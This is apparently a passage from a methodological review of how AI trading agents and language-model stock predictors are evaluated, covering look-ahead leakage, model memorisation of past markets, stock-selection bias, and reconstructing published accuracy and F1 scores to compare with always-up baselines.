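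FinAgent earned 14.0% a year on stocks that had recently risen, compared with 9.9% for buy-and-hold. However, its alpha of 6.6% a year had a p-value of 0.35, and its average Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buy-and-hold.

| Average Sharpe ratio | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in bull markets and too aggressive in bear markets. The evidence for the bear-market claim is weak because the figures come only from 2008, and a negative Sharpe ratio is not a reliable measure of the size of a loss. For example, a strategy that trails cash by 30 points with a volatility of 40% has a ratio of −0.75, which is better than the −1 of a strategy that trails cash by 5 points with a volatility of 5%.

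Both agents are early designs that ran on models from 2024, so newer systems need their own tests.

### How the future leaks into a test

A simulation over past years is only fair if the model could have known its inputs at the time. Even a few hours can matter. Wang's headline rule went from a profit to a loss once the simulation used publication times instead of dates. Xu, Wang and colleagues list less obvious ways that later information can get in, in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026). A company may revise its accounts months after first publishing them, a news site may correct a story, and an agent may store a summary that appears to have informed a trade but was written after it.

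Xu and colleagues also describe a formal condition for catching such errors: later data must never change an earlier decision. An evaluator can check it by replacing all data after a certain date with random numbers and running the model again. If any call before that date changes, the simulation is using future data. The check works only if the data have correct publication times, and it cannot detect future information a language model learned in training.

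The choice of stocks can also let in information from the future. Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft are popular test cases because they did well. In FINSABER's long test, buying and holding them returned an average of 22% a year, compared with 6.7% for randomly drawn stocks. Studies of mutual funds estimate that leaving out failed funds distorts returns by only 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year, so hand-picking famous stocks can distort results far more than omitting failures.

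Selection rules that look neutral can have the same fault. Xu and colleagues note that each company used to test the FinCon agent needed more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods. A company that collapsed or faded from view during the test was less likely to qualify. The paper on CryptoTrade, which trades cryptocurrencies, justifies its choice of coins with market values from June 2024, although its main tests took place in 2023.

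### What language models remember

Training a language model on text from 2024 exposes it to information about the markets of 2022. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites tests by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which GPT-4o gave S&P 500 closing levels with an error below 1% for dates within its training period and far larger errors for later dates. An error of 1% is about the size of an ordinary daily move, so this recall would help a model more with monthly trends than with daily direction.

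In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three models 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as how Apple's stock performed in the two months after 15 February 2023. Average scores were 90% for trends and ranged from 85% for prices to 93% for the market's reaction to events. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test, HindsightBench, which shows, hides or changes the date on monthly economic data. The date triggered hindsight in all six models from 2026.

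A faint memory is enough to distort a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a contaminated forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

If a prediction mixes a forecast with a memory of the actual outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall), and the memory has weight w, the prediction's squared error is (1 − w)² times the forecast's. A weight of 0.5 therefore removes 75% of the squared error, and a weight of 0.3 removes 51%.

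The effect on up-or-down calls can be even larger. Without any memory of the outcomes, a model that knows only the example year's base rate would forecast a 60% chance of a rise every day. With a memory weight of 0.2, it would forecast 48% before every fall and 68% before every rise, so every call would be correct even though the probabilities look modest. Real memories vary from day to day, so the improvement would be smaller.

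Li, Zeng and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization in trading results. They ran five agents on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, over two periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market gained about 13.5%. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the 2024 period than in the 2021 period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

They also changed the agents' inputs, for example by removing important news or replacing prices with random ones, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. They attribute this to memory, but the predictions of an agent that always outputs "buy" would also stay the same, so an evaluator should check how often the agents gave each answer.

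Zhang and Stadie show that a drop in performance after the training cutoff is also weak evidence of leakage. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions about events after each model's cutoff, so no model could have read the answers. When they split the questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which researchers usually take as a sign of leakage.

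The likely reason is that a model knows more about the months just before its cutoff, and its knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes alone can separate this legitimate advantage from memory.

### Remedies and their limits

**Testing after the training cutoff** keeps the outcomes out of a model's training data if the developer states the cutoff correctly. Ren and colleagues report that, in HindsightBench, the knowledge of models from 2026 actually ended three to six months before the stated date. An error in that direction makes the test safer, but an evaluator cannot count on it for every model.

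The clean periods are also short. The live part of *PortBench* (2026), for example, covers 12 trading days in July 2026, but it takes about a year of daily predictions to detect even a strong forecaster's skill. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

Keeping the future out of a test also makes it harder to include different kinds of market. The S&P 500 last had a losing calendar year in 2022, and the training data of any model trained since then probably covers it. A recent model therefore can't yet be tested on a long bear market that is absent from its training data.

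Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate memory using information from outside the test. The first compares accuracy on questions just before the cutoff with accuracy on questions just after it. Without memory, accuracy should decline gradually, so a sudden drop at the cutoff suggests memory. This method measures leakage only near that date, and it is less precise when the cutoff is vague.

The second uses an older model as a control. Suppose a model's accuracy drops from 60% to 52% after its cutoff, while an older model that could not have seen either period drops from 55% to 52%. The market probably became 3 points harder to predict, and the other 5 points of the newer model's drop would then be due to memory. This estimate assumes that the change in the market affects both models equally. If the control is too weak, the leakage looks larger than it is.

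Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to leading models and detected leakage in one case. In five models whose scores dropped after the tested cutoffs, they found no significant leakage at those cutoffs. But they used general forecasting questions, and price histories may be easier to memorise.

**Masking names and dates** is easy and allows tests on any year. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which models worked out the hidden names and dates from small clues. Masking is especially hard when the forecast is for a whole market. For example, the S&P 500's fall, rebound and second fall on three successive trading days in March 2020 identify the month even without a date.

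Masking can also change a score for reasons other than memory. In one study that Ren and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 rated news headlines, and trading on its ratings earned more after the researchers removed the company names. Its general knowledge of the companies had apparently distracted it. Telling a model to ignore later events works no better than masking. One model that read company calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk even when told to ignore later events.

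**Training only on earlier text** keeps later information out of the model. ChronoGPT-Instruct is a series of models, one for each year, each trained on text published by then. Its trading signals had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. The true share may be higher, because the restricted models may be less capable.

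This approach requires reliable publication dates for all the text and a new model for every test year. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) notes that leading commercial models frozen at past dates are generally unavailable. It also notes that live trading avoids leakage, since future prices can't appear in the training text, but a live test takes as long as the period it covers.

### What published studies document

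Xu and colleagues checked how well 18 papers on AI trading agents document their tests. They judged each paper on six questions, excluding any that did not fit the paper. On five of the six questions, no paper met the full standard.

| Question | Papers judged | Partly documented | Not documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| When information became available | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model could remember | 16 | 5 | 11 |
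| How the assets were chosen | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of settings and repeated runs | 16 | 15 | 1 |

FinMem reports five repeated trials and a significance test, but its developers chose the risk setting based on the agent's return in the test period. Repeated trials measure how much results vary from run to run, and they do not correct for choosing the best setting afterwards.

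The sixth question was whether a paper reports results for at least two distinct market periods. Xu and colleagues conclude that only four papers do so: CryptoTrade, FS-ReasoningAgent, HedgeAgents and InvestorBench. Their results table counts six, but in the text they exclude FinCon, because it defines a single period of high volatility, and the TiMi agent, because its cases differ by trading pair instead of by period. The standard is also low, since InvestorBench meets it with a comparison for a single asset.

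Of ten papers that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test that lasted a year or more.

Xu and colleagues picked the 18 papers by hand and refined their criteria during the review, so the counts do not describe the whole field. They also judged only what each paper reports, so an undocumented test may still have been sound, though readers can't check.

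## Checking a published claim from its own numbers

Few papers or products publish their individual calls, but most give the accuracy and one or two other scores. These scores all come from the four counts in the two-by-two table of predicted and actual moves. A reader can therefore often work backwards to the table and compare the predictor with one that always predicts up, a comparison the developer left out.

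### Rebuilding the table from accuracy and F1

Let a, b, c and d stand for shares of all periods instead of counts, and e for the error rate, b + c. If F is the F1 for up, then

F = 2a / (2a + e)

Multiplying out gives 2a(1 − F) = eF, and so

a = eF / (2(1 − F))

With the base rate p, the other three cells follow:

- missed rises: c = p − a
- wrong up calls: b = e − c
- right down calls: d = 1 − e − a

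Model A had an accuracy of 60% and an F1 for up of 0.730. Correct up calls therefore made up 0.4 × 0.730 / 0.54 = 0.541 of all days, or 135 of 250. The other cells of the confusion matrix come to 15, 85 and 15 days, which match Model A's actual counts.

Without p, a reader can still find a and d, but not how the errors divide between missed rises and missed falls. For a stock index, anyone can work out p from public prices if the paper gives the dates, the horizon and the definition of "up".

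Rounding limits how precisely this method can recover counts. If a paper gives Model A's F1 as 0.73, the unrounded value is between 0.725 and 0.735, which allows 132 to 138 correct up calls. If the paper gives F1 to three decimals, only 135 fits.

Some papers leave out the base rate but give accuracy, precision (P) and recall (R) for up. The missed rises are then p(1 − R) of all periods and the wrong up calls are p(R/P − R). Together they equal e, so

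p = e / (1 + R/P − 2R)

Chen's benchmark provides a test of this formula, which gives a base rate of 52.6% for each of the three models built from decision trees. This matches the 52.57% that Chen reports for always-up. Chen also reports a 95% interval for XGBoost's accuracy, from 54.9% to 62.1%, and always-up is below that range.

### Scores that do not fit together

Published scores sometimes contradict each other. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a way to detect this, which the free software *mlscorecheck* (2023) implements. Given the number of positive and negative cases, the software checks whether any possible table of correct and incorrect predictions reproduces all the published scores after rounding. If none does, either a score or the description of the test is wrong. Using an earlier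 version of the method, Fazekas and Kovács examined more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. Most of the papers ranked algorithms by figures that were not comparable, even though they all used the same images.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example of a test with 50 positive and 150 negative cases, recalls of 84% and 94%, and an accuracy of 91.33%. At those recalls, the predictor gets 42 positives and 141 negatives right, or 183 of 200, which is an accuracy of 91.5%. No whole number of correct predictions out of 200 gives 91.33%.

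A mismatch is not always a mistake, because many researchers publish each score as an average over several test sets, and those averages need not fit a single table. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, the averaged scores implied a base rate of 21.3% when the true rate was 20%.

*TRACE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model and a database of links between companies to forecast whether S&P 500 stocks will rise the next day. It reports an accuracy of 55.1%, a precision of 55.7%, a recall of 71.5% and an F1 of 60.8%, but that precision and recall give an F1 of 62.6%. Averaging over days or runs may explain the gap, because the average of several F1 scores is never higher than the F1 of the average precision and recall.

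If the other three figures describe one table of predictions and outcomes, they imply that stocks rose 52.6% of the time and that TRACE called "up" 68% of the time. Its accuracy is 2.5 points above always-up, which counts in its favour, but its F1 is lower than always-up's 68.9%. Its 71.5% recall is only 3.5 points above the 68% expected from a random forecaster that called "up" as often. The strength of the evidence from the 2.5-point gain depends on the number of separate test days, because hundreds of stocks on one day mostly move together.

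### Language models reading company data and news

In *Combining Financial Data and News Articles for Stock Price Movement Prediction*, Elahi and Taghvaei (2024) gave seven language models the recent accounts of 20 heavily traded companies and excerpts from the news. The models had to predict whether each share price would rise over the next three and six months. Elahi and Taghvaei judge them mainly by weighted F1, and report that the price rose in 56.4% of test cases at three months and 70.1% at six.

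Always predicting up gives an F1 of zero for down, so its weighted F1 is p times its F1 for up, or 2p²/(1 + p). This is 0.41 at three months and 0.58 at six months. The table lists these values beside those of the model with the highest weighted F1 at each horizon.

| | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of rises | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Always-up, weighted F1 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Best model, weighted F1 | 0.592 (GPT-3.5) | 0.591 (GPT-4) |
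| Always-up, accuracy | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Best model, accuracy | 60.4% | 58.9% |

On these figures, the six-month model barely beats always-up on weighted F1 and is 11 points less accurate. But the 70.1% is probably wrong. Accuracy is an average of the two recalls, weighted by how often the market rose and fell, so

p = (accuracy − recall for down) / (recall for up − recall for down)

For GPT-3.5 without worked examples at six months, this gives (0.565 − 0.333) / (0.745 − 0.333), or 56.3%. Every other six-month result with a wide gap between the recalls also gives about 56%. The relation would still hold if the results were averaged over repeated runs on the same cases.

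The number of cases doesn't fit either. Elahi and Taghvaei describe 120 test prompts, but 56.4% of 120 is 67.7, which is not a whole number of cases. The scores of LLaMA3 70B without worked examples fit 110 cases exactly, with the model correctly calling 48 of 62 rises and 16 of 48 falls. Its seven scores are also identical at three and six months, so Elahi and Taghvaei may have scored the six-month calls against the three-month outcomes. If so, always-up's weighted F1 is 0.41 in both columns, and the six-month results do not show how well the models forecast six months ahead. Checking this would require the six-month counts of correct and incorrect calls for rises and for falls.

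The three-month result is evidence of some information, but less than the gap between 0.592 and 0.41 suggests. GPT-3.5 called "up" about 68% of the time, and a random forecaster that called "up" equally often would have a weighted F1 of about 0.51. GPT-3.5's accuracy is four points higher than that of always predicting "up", a difference of about four cases. If the 110 cases were independent, its Matthews correlation of 0.175 would give a Pesaran-Timmermann statistic of 1.8 and a p-value of about 3%. But companies that share the same three months are not independent cases. The result was also the best of 18 combinations of model and prompt at that horizon, so its p-value would have to be below 0.3% to pass a Bonferroni correction.

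A small change to the prompt reversed the calls of LLaMA2 7B, one of the weaker models. Without worked examples, it called 99.7% of the rises correctly and 0.8% of the falls. With two examples, one rise and one fall, it called 0.6% of the rises correctly and 99.2% of the falls. Both times, it made almost the same call regardless of the company.

The results may also reflect memory, since the news articles date from October 2021 to January 2024, a period that some of the models may have read about in training. Elahi and Taghvaei replaced company names with a placeholder to prevent this, but the sample prompt they print hides the name only in the final question. The rest of the prompt refers to Amazon and gives the dates of its accounts. Testing each model on dates after its training cutoff would separate forecasting from memory.

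### "Buy" signals from annual reports

Bock (2024), in *Generating long-horizon stock "buy" signals with a neural language model*, trained a small language model on the annual reports of 477 companies in the S&P 500. The model labels each report "buy" if it predicts a higher share price after 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, and "sell" otherwise. Bock's headline result is a macro-F1 of 0.62, but that is the F1 for "buy" alone. The macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "buy" and "sell", is 0.51 at both six and nine months, close to 0.5, the maximum for forecasts without skill.

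Bock also compares the model's F1 for "buy" with a random benchmark and finds an advantage of 0.048 to 0.093. But the benchmark matches random guessing that picks "buy" half the time, while the model predicted "buy" for 56% to 66% of reports. Part of the advantage therefore comes from predicting "buy" more often. Bock publishes the recall and number of cases for each class, so a reader can rebuild the tables and calculate the F1 of random guessing with the model's own share of "buy" predictions.

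| Horizon | Model's F1 for "buy" | Bock's random benchmark | Coin matched to the model | Always "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.583 | 0.535 | 0.580 | 0.730 |
| 6 months | 0.621 | 0.561 | 0.615 | 0.780 |
| 9 months | 0.621 | 0.528 | 0.606 | 0.718 |
| 12 months | 0.592 | 0.536 | 0.569 | 0.732 |

The model's advantage shrinks to between 0.003 and 0.023 against the matched coin. Its accuracy is 52% to 54%, while always predicting "buy" would have been right 56% to 64% of the time. An investor would have been better off ignoring the "sell" calls.

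The predictions may contain a little information at the longest horizon. At 12 months the two recalls add up to 1.054, and the count test on 4,567 reports gives a z-score of about 3.6. At three months the sum is 1.009 and the z-score is only 0.6. However, companies that report in the same season face the same market for the following year, so the data contain only about ten yearly groups, and the evidence at 12 months is much weaker than a z-score of 3.6 would normally indicate.

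Bock's data split is a further problem, similar to the one in Sürek and Lau's study. No company appears in both the training and the test data, but reports from the same year appear in both. A model could learn from the training companies' reports, for example, that shares mostly rose after texts mentioning the pandemic, and apply this to the test companies. Testing each filing year separately, with a model trained only on earlier reports, would show whether the 12-month result holds up.

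### AUC, a score without a threshold

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's scores rank up days above down days, before a threshold turns the scores into calls. It is the share of all pairs of one up day and one down day in which the up day has the higher score, with ties counting one half. Scores unrelated to the market give an AUC of 0.5 on average, whatever the base rate.

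Suppose a model puts the chance of a rise at 62%, 58% and 55% on three days that rose, and at 57% and 54% on two days that fell. Of the six pairs of one up day and one down day, the up day has the higher probability in five, so the AUC is 0.83. With a threshold of 50%, the same model predicts a rise on all five days and is as accurate as always-up. The AUC therefore reflects information in the probabilities that is lost when they are converted to up-or-down predictions.

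AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model's probabilities can be far too confident without changing it. Baygin and colleagues built three versions of one model, all with an AUC of 0.825, but only one gave accurate probabilities. An investor also can't tell from a good AUC whether any threshold would have beaten buy-and-hold.

Zhengyu Ding's *Application of Deep Learning Methods in Predicting Stock Market Direction* compares an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, with logistic regression at predicting whether the average S&P 500 stock would rise the next day. The base rates and the last three rows of the table come from the formulas above.

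| | Logistic regression | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| F1 for up | 0.679 | 0.688 |
| Implied base rate | 52.6% | 53.4% |
| F1 of always-up | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Share of up calls | 95% | 91% |
| Recall for down | 5% | 12% |

Ding concludes that both models predict better than chance and that the LSTM is clearly more accurate. But the logistic regression is slightly less accurate than always predicting "up". The LSTM beats that baseline by 1.6 points, so it may have some predictive skill. The share of up days differs between the two tests, so the models were not tested on quite the same days. About a third of the 2.5-point gap in accuracy comes from the LSTM's easier test.

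A test period of 631 days with 337 rises reproduces the LSTM's scores almost to the fifth decimal. Over that period, the LSTM would have made 58 down calls, 34 of them correct. The count test gives a p-value of about 4%, but a one-tailed McNemar test against always predicting a rise gives 12%.

Ding describes the AUC of both models as close to 0.5 and shows the curves, without giving a number. When scores have no relation to the market, the standard error of the AUC is

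√((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁N₂))

where N₁ is the number of falls and N₂ the number of rises. For 631 days this is 0.023, so chance alone would often produce anything from 0.455 to 0.545. Skill small enough to be realistic would fall within that range. To settle whether the LSTM is better, Ding would need to publish both AUCs, with intervals, for the same days.

Ding's dataset has 1,048,576 records, exactly the number of rows an Excel worksheet can hold, so opening the file in Excel may have cut off the rest.

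The AUC is most useful when a model's other scores match those of always-up, the rule that predicts a rise every day. Wang, Cui and Li (2025), in *Trend-encoded Probabilistic Multi-Order Model*, tested a method called TeMoP on nine stock indices and concluded that it was more accurate and more stable than eight other models. On the Nasdaq Composite, which rose on 59.9% of the test days, TeMoP had an accuracy of 0.599 and an F1 of 0.749, the same as always-up. Averaged over the nine indices, TeMoP had an accuracy of 56.2% and an F1 of 0.716, compared with about 55.5% and 0.714 for always-up. Its scores were therefore stable mostly because the share of rising days was stable.

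TeMoP's AUC on the Nasdaq was 0.531, within one standard error of chance. Its best AUC, 0.586 on the S&P 500, was about 2.5 standard errors above chance, but it was also the highest of nine. Wang and colleagues describe their AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve. An uninformative model would score about 0.6 or more on that measure for the Nasdaq, but the comparison model that always predicted "up" scored 0.500, so the figures appear to be the ordinary ROC AUC.

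### The figures a report should give

Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, surveyed what 75 papers disclose about their tests of trading with language models. Of these papers, 63% compare the result with buy-and-hold or an index, but 51% deduct no trading costs. The median test lasted 12 months. In 23 papers, the only safeguard against data snooping is a reported number of trials, and 13 of those papers count only repeated runs of one design. Language models coded the disclosures, with a second pass on 18 of the papers. Zhang sells research tools in this field, but has published the codes and the supporting quotations so readers can check them.

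Better reporting takes little space. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) reports 939 rises and 1,602 falls in its hourly test. It compares the model's accuracy with the 63.05% that always predicting a fall would score, and also reports balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and AUC.

For a market-trend predictor, a reader needs these figures:

- **Base rate:** the share of periods that rose in the test, with the horizon and the definition of "up".
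- **The four counts:** from one pooled test, or separately for each test set. Sürek and Lau's counts, for example, were enough to calculate three different p-values.
- **F1 for up and F1 for down:** as separate numbers, with the formula for any average of them.
- **Share of up calls:** for the comparison with a matched coin.
- **Exposure:** the strategy's average exposure and its timing gain.
- **Costs:** the cost assumed per trade, the number of trades, and the cost at which the advantage over buy-and-hold disappears.
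- **Results by period:** the start and end dates, with the counts and returns for rising, falling and flat periods.
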